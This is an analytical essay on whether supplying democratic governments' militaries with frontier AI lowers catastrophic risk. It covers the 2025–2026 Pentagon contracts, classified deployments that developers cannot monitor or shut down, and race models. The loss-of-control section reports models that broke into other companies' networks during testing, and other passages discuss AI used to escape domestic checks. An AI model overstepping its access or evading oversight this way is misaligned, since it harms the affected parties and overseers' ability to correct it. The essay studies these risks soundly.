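# The Argument That Equipping Democratic Governments with Frontier AI Reduces Catastrophic Risk

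## What governments receive, and which catastrophes are at issue

Several leading AI companies hold that equipping democratic governments with frontier AI reduces catastrophic risk. Supporters of this view expect autocracies to use powerful AI for repression and conquest, so they conclude that the world is safer if democracies' armed forces and intelligence services have better AI than their rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and other democracies. Critics answer that the argument assumes the governments receiving the AI will behave well.

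Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software and, with access to tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. The companies that train these models are called developers, and the four that matter most here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, of humans losing control of AI, or of a lasting seizure of power.

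The soldiers, analysts and officials who use a democratic government's AI models answer to the executive, the part of government that commands the military, the police and the agencies under a president or prime minister. Domestic checks are the institutions and people that can stop an executive at home: courts, legislatures, elections, the press, and officials who refuse orders.

### Building, testing and equipping

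A developer can build frontier AI in a democracy without giving the state any special access to it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that democracies should lead in AI because the political systems where the most advanced AI originates will shape the rules for its use. Most of its recommendations, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would not equip the military with AI. But it also recommends faster adoption of AI in business and the public sector, and this part of its argument for leading comes close to an argument for equipping governments.

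Testing agreements give a government narrower access, letting it learn what a model can do without entitling it to use the model in its own operations. *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Department of Commerce, examine their models for security risks before release. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) adds that the office will assess models after release.

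Equipping a government means giving it that working access. An agency may use a model defensively, for example to find holes in its own software, or use it to plan military operations and analyse intelligence. A company can have different relationships with different parts of the same state. In spring 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was shutting Anthropic out of its contracts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed the exclusion, says that Anthropic was meanwhile giving other government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

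### The July 2025 agreements

Scientific American noted that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified US systems. It began running there in late 2024 on a platform from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. The larger step came on July 14, 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out largely by itself, for warfighting, intelligence and office work.

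The companies described the work differently. OpenAI (2025), which had announced its award a month earlier, listed health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence. In its notice of the same award, quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Anthropic promised prototypes tuned on Pentagon data and help anticipating how adversaries might use AI. xAI offered custom models for national security and engineers with security clearances.

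The contracts were not public until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In them, all four companies agree to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

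The papers describe an arrangement closer to a joint project than to a software purchase. The developers provide their best language models, brief officials on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to brief the military on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies may receive test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, also places company engineers inside the military, including in the combatant commands that direct operations in the field.

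The developers also agreed to forecast the dangers of their own future models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that such forecasts tend to focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. If officials learn about AI's capabilities and threats from the companies selling it, the government's belief that it needs frontier AI is not independent evidence that it does.

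Contract papers show what the parties planned but are a poor guide to actual use, which is less well documented. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets.

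Much of the rest is office work. Service members can now use versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified information, and Fortune (2026) points out that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and heavy on documents, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The tools for this work lag behind what a private customer can buy. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they had done in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents. This office work does little to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, so the argument depends on the classified uses and on what stronger models will make possible there.

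The suppliers have changed since 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic was not among them because it had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official told Vincent that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September.

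### Where the model runs

When a member of the public uses Claude or ChatGPT, the request goes over the internet to machines that the developer runs or rents. The developer can therefore monitor requests, screen them with a classifier (a second program that looks for dangerous content), block an answer, close an account, or replace the model with a newer one. The model is also trained to refuse some requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon would like fewer such refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract language to that effect, which OpenAI says it rejected.

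A classified network is closed to the public internet, so a developer cannot serve it from its ordinary machines. It can instead hand over a copy of the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described this arrangement for Claude Gov, the model Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and cloud companies and the Pentagon run their own tests before approving it for use. After that, the model does not learn or change, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, the company has to train a new model and supply it as a replacement. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program cannot stop anything.

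According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a company filing, there is no "kill switch". Anthropic had good reason to stress its powerlessness, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. But the government produced no evidence to the contrary, and the description is accurate whoever wins the wider dispute. A federal appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

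After handover, the developer's rules apply only as contract terms. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these terms "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could neither see a breach nor prevent one by technical means.

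OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement, a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. If this is accurate, the developer can still see some of what the government does with the system. Outsiders cannot check, because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section in the copy that The Intercept received. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

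### Four kinds of catastrophe

"Catastrophic risk" covers several quite different events, and an argument that is persuasive about one of them may fail for another.

The most familiar catastrophe is an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties, in which a group or state uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break the computer systems that hospitals, power and water depend on. Anthropic worries especially about open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. It cites an independent assessment in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than US frontier models did. That result measures how willing the models were to answer, not how much their answers would help an attacker.

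A loss-of-control catastrophe would occur if AI systems pursued aims that nobody intended, a failure known as misalignment, and people could no longer correct or stop them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and added that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. The Intercept mentions disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they were the same sort of failure on a small scale.

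The catastrophes developers mention most often are great-power war and domination by an autocracy. Anthropic says that frontier AI will shape the military balance, and that a regime that controls a new model could turn its abilities into fielded weapons within weeks. Both dangers come from rivalry between states, but guarding against domination can raise the risk of war, because a country that fears falling hopelessly behind may choose to fight early.

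Another catastrophe is the seizure of power at home, in which people who already hold office use AI to escape domestic checks. It could happen suddenly, as a self-coup, or through years of democratic backsliding. Writing about China, Anthropic says that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, which limited its reach, and that powerful AI may remove this need. The same reasoning applies to other countries. A president whose orders no longer pass through people able to refuse them is free of one of the checks that a constitution takes for granted. In a January 2026 essay that the court quoted, Amodei acknowledged the danger and called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

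Equipping a government can both reduce and increase these risks. A model that picks out intercepted messages suggesting a plot to release a pathogen makes an attack less likely. The same model could identify protest organisers from domestic messages, perhaps with only a slight technical change. An agent that defends military networks at superhuman speed may blunt an autocracy's attack, but using it puts an imperfectly understood system where the stakes are highest and supervision is hardest. Military advantage may deter a rival or frighten it into acting hastily, and Anthropic itself warns that a close race tempts companies to skip safety measures.

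The classified installation likewise has both benefits and a risk. It keeps secrets from foreign spies and stops a private company from interfering in a military operation, but it also removes an outsider who might have noticed the executive turning the system on the country's own citizens.

We therefore can't conclude much from a lower risk of one catastrophe until we weigh it against the increases in other risks, which depend on who holds office, what the contracts allow and which checks still work. The question is whether giving a democracy's executive working access to frontier AI for military and intelligence operations lowers the overall chance of catastrophe, compared with only building the models in democracies and letting governments test them, and if so, under what conditions.

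## The developers' argument, premise by premise

The developers make their case in essays, policy papers and newspaper articles for different audiences, and none of these lays out the whole argument in order. The strongest version runs like this:

1. Powerful AI will bring decisive military and economic power.
2. An autocracy that held it could repress its own people permanently and dominate other countries.
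3. A democratic lead prevents this and leaves room for safety work.
4. The lead protects no one unless democratic governments themselves hold and use the systems.
5. Those governments will use them within limits.

If all five are true, equipping democratic governments with frontier AI lowers catastrophic risk.

The first three premises support only the claim that democracies should build and hold the strongest AI, ahead of autocratic rivals. Someone could accept all three and still want the Pentagon to have no more than the right to test it. Premise 4 extends the argument to equipping democratic governments with that AI, and premise 5 must be true for this to be safe.

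### Why a lead would matter

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Premise 1 is therefore about systems well beyond the ones the Pentagon bought in 2025. In January 2026, Amodei thought such systems could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He also said he was not claiming that the dangers were certain or even likely.

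Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been much firmer in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, could do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons. Aschenbrenner expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

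The Gulf War shows the effect a gap in fielded weapons can have, but premise 1 depends on how quickly a gap in AI produces one, and the war is not evidence of that. Someone still has to build and test the drones. Aschenbrenner grants that frictions could slow this process, but he expects robots to build the factories too.

Amodei's confidence has grown. In January he was "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it his "very strong belief" that AI would reset geopolitics as much as nuclear weapons had, and perhaps more. He wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Even this claim depends on something close to the country of geniuses arriving soon.

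Premise 2 makes one claim about repression at home and another about domination abroad. Amodei names four tools that could serve either purpose: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that reads a whole population's communications, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". Repression could become permanent once it no longer depended on human enforcers. Situational Awareness describes a robotic police force programmed for perfect obedience, which would end the risk of coups or revolts.

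Amodei argues that other countries could counter drones and hacking, with their own drones and better cyberdefence, only if they had comparably powerful AI. Countries without it might never catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader's advantage may compound. But he concedes that a balance of power would leave each autocracy free to repress its own population.

If the catastrophe includes permanent repression inside China, defending the democracies will not prevent it. Stopping it would require containing or weakening the Chinese state, and Amodei does want democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His version of the argument therefore covers offensive operations as well as defence.

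The best-known form of premise 3 is the "entente strategy", which Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei presented the strategy as his "current guess" and credited a then-forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, with roughly the same plan.

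Three months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for a US-led coalition in The Washington Post. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes his claim that the world would get either a global AI advanced by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one, with "no third option". Altman was more specific than Amodei about near-term harm, warning that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons. He gave no argument for ruling out a third option, such as an agreement between rivals to limit the technology.

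The other half of premise 3 is about safety. Aschenbrenner supposes that a developer might need to pause for six months during very rapid progress to make sure its systems were under control. A country could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and warns that a closer race could make governments reluctant to regulate. Amodei's January essay describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. They would still have to choose to do so, and he has since asked them to in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

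### From leading to equipping

In 2024 Altman called for four steps: better security to protect the coalition's lead, far more data centres and power plants, rules on AI exports and foreign investment, and new ways to set global norms. None of them involves giving AI models to soldiers, so they do not include premise 4.

In a single announcement, Google DeepMind moved from arguing that democracies should lead in AI towards equipping their governments with it. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Google dropped its promises, first made in 2018, not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In the same update, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", which is premise 3. Unlike the deleted promises, premise 3 doesn't address what a government might do with the technology, and it gives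 no reason for deleting those promises.

OpenAI took longer, writing in October 2024 that AI could help democracies deter adversaries and even prevent wars (OpenAI, 2024). Its examples were modest: helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defence, cutting paperwork at the US foreign aid agency, and perhaps doing more bioscience with the national laboratories. OpenAI still forbade anyone to use its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

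Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes the company's next initiative, OpenAI for Countries, as a plan to help other countries build data centres that would offer their citizens local versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) called this building on "democratic AI rails", and a companion paper on security listed a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among the company's guiding principles. That phrase specifies where the AI comes from but not how the country receiving it is governed, so the programme can extend American leadership without making any government more accountable.

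OpenAI stated premise 4 most fully in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships. It argued that democratic governments need powerful AI, first to defend against threats that AI makes worse, and second to understand the technology well enough to govern it. The second reason does not support equipping an army. Officials would learn much of what they need to know from access to models for testing. The bodies that most need AI for oversight are courts, auditors and legislatures, and giving them better tools would strengthen domestic checks rather than the executive.

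Amodei relies on the first reason. In January he gave it as Anthropic's motive for supplying defence and intelligence agencies, and wrote of arming democracies that "I simply don't think there is any other way". By June he had listed what a coalition should produce together, including AI-powered drones, AI-led cyberdefences, computing power for classified work and shared intelligence. Anthropic's *2028* gives the most concrete illustration, a scenario in which Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones but the Chinese state has adopted AI faster. In it, the democracies get no security advantage from the technology they invented.

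*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, goes further than any developer. Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will bring the leading AI companies into one national project, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing. He thinks it reckless to leave such a weapon under the command of "a random CEO". In his view, the state would control frontier AI, and the developers would be more like contractors than suppliers who set their own terms.

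As worded, premise 4 is too strong. Anthropic reports that with access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That protects everyone who uses Firefox, and no government needed access to the model. A weaker premise is easier to defend: some threats, such as an attack by another country's armed forces, can be met only by a state with comparable tools. The argument can proceed from this premise, but it then justifies supplying models only for work that nobody outside the state can do.

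### Will the recipients keep within limits?

Amodei's writing changed most on premise 5. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he hardly discussed misuse by democratic governments and assumed without argument that the coalition would behave well. He hoped that if democracies controlled the most powerful AI, the technology might come to favour democracy everywhere, and he imagined it making courts more impartial and public services easier to use.

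Fifteen months later, Amodei ranked democracies second on his list of actors who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. He still wanted to equip democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits". He compared them to an immune system, which fights disease but sometimes attacks the body. He argued that democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around them. He added that these safeguards were already eroding in some democracies.

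He proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder to judge because they have legitimate uses, so he asked for guardrails and for more than a handful of "fingers on the button". He also argued that existing law might not be enough, because the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. Nobody could sort through so many recordings before, but AI could use them to map the loyalties of most citizens.

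*2028*, which Anthropic published four months later, includes none of this and sets no condition on how democratic governments use AI themselves. The paper's focus on China may explain the omission, but a policymaker who read only *2028* would find premises 1 to 3 and much of premise 4, with no indication that premise 5 was in doubt.

In June 2026 the condition came back in a stronger form. Existing legal protections, Amodei wrote, "are not fully equipped to counter this threat". He proposed new ones:

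- a court or legal panel with access to an "off switch" for autonomous weapons;
- a ban on using such weapons domestically;
- an end to the government's freedom to buy Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis;
- a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as good as the government's.

Members of his coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like these. The proposal is weakest on enforcement, because each country would keep full authority over its own affairs and Amodei describes no way to suspend a member that broke the rule. The United States would be the hardest member to suspend, since the coalition would depend on American models.

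From January 2026 onwards, then, Amodei no longer predicts that governments will keep within limits, as in premise 5, but argues that they will if somebody makes them. OpenAI takes a similar position, conceding in its principles that putting powerful AI "in the hands of any government risks concentrating power". The principles rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, for the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and for evading oversight, and they allow the company to suspend or end a partnership. But OpenAI also does not rule out working with allies that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Premise 5 would need a separate defence for such a partner, because the usual one relies on democratic institutions.

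Only Aschenbrenner asserts premise 5 outright. He calls his case "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-tested institutions. In *IV. The Project* he argues that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for hundreds of years, and that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. He thinks the government must take charge "regardless of the Administration".

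Aschenbrenner's case for premise 2 undermines this premise. The obedient machines that would protect a dictator from coups would also replace the general who refuses a president's illegal order. Aschenbrenner relies on the record of human armies, which becomes less relevant the more completely AI replaces them. Courts and elections would remain, but they too depend on armed people accepting their decisions.

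The texts agree about the lead and part ways on premise 5:

| Text | A democratic lead (premises 1–3) | Governments must hold the systems (premise 4) | They will keep within limits (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Firmly asserted | Asserted, as a government-led project | Asserted, on the record of constitutional checks |
| Altman in Ma, July 2024 | Firmly asserted | Not among his four steps | Not among his four steps |
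| Amodei, October 2024 | A "current guess" | Implied by military superiority | Assumed |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Asserted, with doubts about timing | Firmly asserted | A condition |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Firmly asserted | Implied by faster state adoption | No condition set |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Firmly asserted | Firmly asserted | A condition that needs new laws |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Asserted | Firmly asserted | A condition, with limits set by the company |

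### Supply came first

If premise 5 is a condition, the developers' conclusion holds only when that condition is met, and they did not wait for that before supplying the government. Claude was running on classified systems by late 2024, within months of *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the Pentagon contracts followed in July 2025. Amodei set out his limits in January 2026, and in June he was still asking for laws to enforce them.

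OpenAI followed the same order, publishing its principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* on July 8, 2026, months after its agreement with the Pentagon. It said the principles applied to that existing work. One principle is that OpenAI should not deploy powerful AI where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee its use. A month later, in a post on democratic oversight, OpenAI wrote that traditional oversight becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams with paper-era methods must review systems working at machine speed. Taken strictly, the two statements would rule out many fast-moving military uses until the overseers have better tools. The principles avoid that result by letting the company go ahead in some cases while the rules catch up, even in sensitive settings where it has little visibility.

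The developers did set some limits on the use of their models. Anthropic gave up classified work rather than drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says its agreement contained restrictions from the start. These terms substituted for the missing laws, but they bind a government only while it wants that supplier's models, and the Pentagon soon found other suppliers.

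Developers have a reasonable case for supplying first. The models of 2025 could not have run a police state, early work with agencies can show where the rules fall short, and a developer that stays away has no say in the terms. The first reason weakens as models improve, and by June 2026 Amodei thought the "country of geniuses" might be only a year or two away. Mistakes are also hard to reverse, because Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude once it is on a classified network.

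Amodei could answer that China will not wait for Congress to act. This may be true, but he would then no longer be relying on premise 5. He would instead be accepting some risk of abuse at home to avoid a worse danger from abroad, which requires an open comparison of the two risks.

### The charge of self-interest

The people who make this argument tend to profit from it. The Decoder reported that critics of Amodei's January essay accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. In June, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing. The recommendations in *2028* would also help Anthropic's business. Tighter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, action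 against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) would stop them copying its work, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers.

Others face the same charge. Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) complains that Altman's July 2024 agenda mainly requested government money and contained no concrete safety proposals. According to Axios, OpenAI's huge investments depend partly on global expansion to pay off. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that Aschenbrenner launched his essays together with an investment fund for the technology they describe.

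The standard reply is that a developer's motive does not refute its argument. If powerful AI would let an autocracy rule forever, that is true whether or not Anthropic profits from saying so. Anyone can check the casualties of the Gulf War or the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang without trusting a developer. Amodei has also argued against his own interest at times. He lists AI companies among the dangers, admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job, and wants the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models.

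The reply is weaker where the public has to take a developer's word. Outsiders can't easily judge how close powerful AI is or how well the safeguards on a classified system work, and a company with something to sell has reason to overstate both. Motive also suggests where to look for gaps in the argument. One would expect a supplier to say a lot about the enemy and little about the customer. *2028* does this, but Amodei's January and June essays do not.

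A writer in Current Affairs makes a harsher criticism that does not depend on profit. The writer observes that Amodei explains the terrible power of these systems and then works to give them to the US military, under a president the writer regards as an unhinged imperialist. The objection is to premise 5, so Amodei's sincerity does not answer it. The more seriously one takes his warnings about what AI could do for a ruler, the more evidence one should want about the ruler who receives it.

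## Does a democratic lead make catastrophe less likely?

According to premise 3, a democratic lead would give developers time to test a powerful model, find out why it misbehaves and retrain it, whereas a close race with China would not.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team has won, only its own precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

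Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, which is roughly true of companies that can test each other's public models. The leader then only has to worry about the runner-up. If the gap between their capabilities is Δ, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

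Suppose team A has capability 0.9, team B has capability 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.3, so its safety level is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. A can't be more careful because B would then try to overtake it. At A's current safety level, B's expected payoff from letting A win is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3, so it has no reason to try. But if A raised its safety to 0.8, B could win with a safety level, and an expected payoff, of just under 0.5. That is more than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it would get by letting A win, so B would try to overtake A, and A would have to lower its safety to stay ahead.

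The same formula gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity:

| A's lead over B | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Disaster becomes less likely down each column as the lead grows, as premise 3 claims, and more likely across each row as hostility grows. The risk depends only on the ratio of lead to hostility, so a country that doubled its lead in a way that also doubled hostility would not reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects.

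The model also depends on the gap between the first- and second-place developers, whoever they are. In 2026 both were American companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of US firms racing for customers and investors, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. A two-year lead over China gives Anthropic no room to slow down if OpenAI is two months behind. The American companies would first have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

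*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) provides some experimental support for the mechanism. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it built up a risk to the player, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all pushed players towards unsafe choices, and appetite for risk alone did not explain the results.

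We can't infer much about what a government would do from a game with small stakes. But the result is a problem for premise 3, because someone is always behind, and a longer American lead could make Chinese developers more reckless. That wouldn't matter in the mathematical model, where only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality the second-best AI could cause one too.

### How large is the lead?

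The top American models are months ahead of China's. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models "several months or more" behind, and Anthropic gave a similar estimate in May 2026. The lead can also shrink quickly. Anthropic told the US Congress in 2025 that one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, had temporarily cut it from 18 months to 6.

The lead in computing power is much larger, though the estimates measure different things. In testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) estimated that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total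 AI computing power as China.

Policy could change these numbers considerably. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement of export controls would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12. With strict enforcement, the advantage in 2030 would be 17 times if China's chip industry did badly and 5 times if it did well. With looser controls, it would be 5 times and 3 times respectively.

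Nine times the computing power has so far produced models that are only a few months ahead. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centres abroad and distillation for the small gap, and says that stopping these might produce the 12 to 24 month lead it hopes for. That figure is more a target than a forecast, since it comes from a scenario in which the US government has followed Anthropic's recommendations.

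Parrack gives a reason to think a democratic lead is achievable. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, and if nothing leaked, the American developer would pull ahead each year by almost eleven months of research at its rival's pace. But leaks do happen, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for as long as China could steal the models or the methods behind them. Developers are not on track to stop a determined state from doing so.

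The calculation also assumes that the American developer works at full speed. Time spent on safety can't be spent extending the lead, so a country trying to build a 24-month lead has a reason to postpone the safety work that the lead is supposed to allow time for.

### Objections to seeking a lead

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that winning the race is worthless if nobody can control the resulting AI. He therefore considers the entente strategy bad for American security, whatever one thinks of China. In the race model's terms, he denies that a team can achieve complete safety, no matter how much it gives up. If safety could not exceed 0.5, then at enmity 0.5, extending a lead beyond 0.25 would add no safety, and half of all victories would end in disaster.

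Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful about what extra time can achieve. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and writes that a year or two of extra work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The main dispute is over how long the control problem will take to solve. A lead is very valuable if two years of hard work can mostly solve it, but if it takes twenty, a lead mainly determines whose AI escapes control. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and the developers' argument depends on the shorter one.

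Even if a democratic lead does not make catastrophe less likely, a Chinese victory would not help. Tegmark's objection supports an agreement that nobody builds such systems. The usual reply is that no such agreement is possible, because the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject it as a description of AI. They argue that a country that races endangers itself by giving up some safety for speed, and also makes its opponent more likely to race. If American restraint would make Chinese restraint more likely, racing is not necessarily the best choice for the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder.

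A long lead may also provoke an attack, even if it is meant as a safety margin. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, perhaps by hacking the rival's training runs or, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a similar warning from a 2025 FP Analytics report that China might move against Taiwan or American interests if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI.

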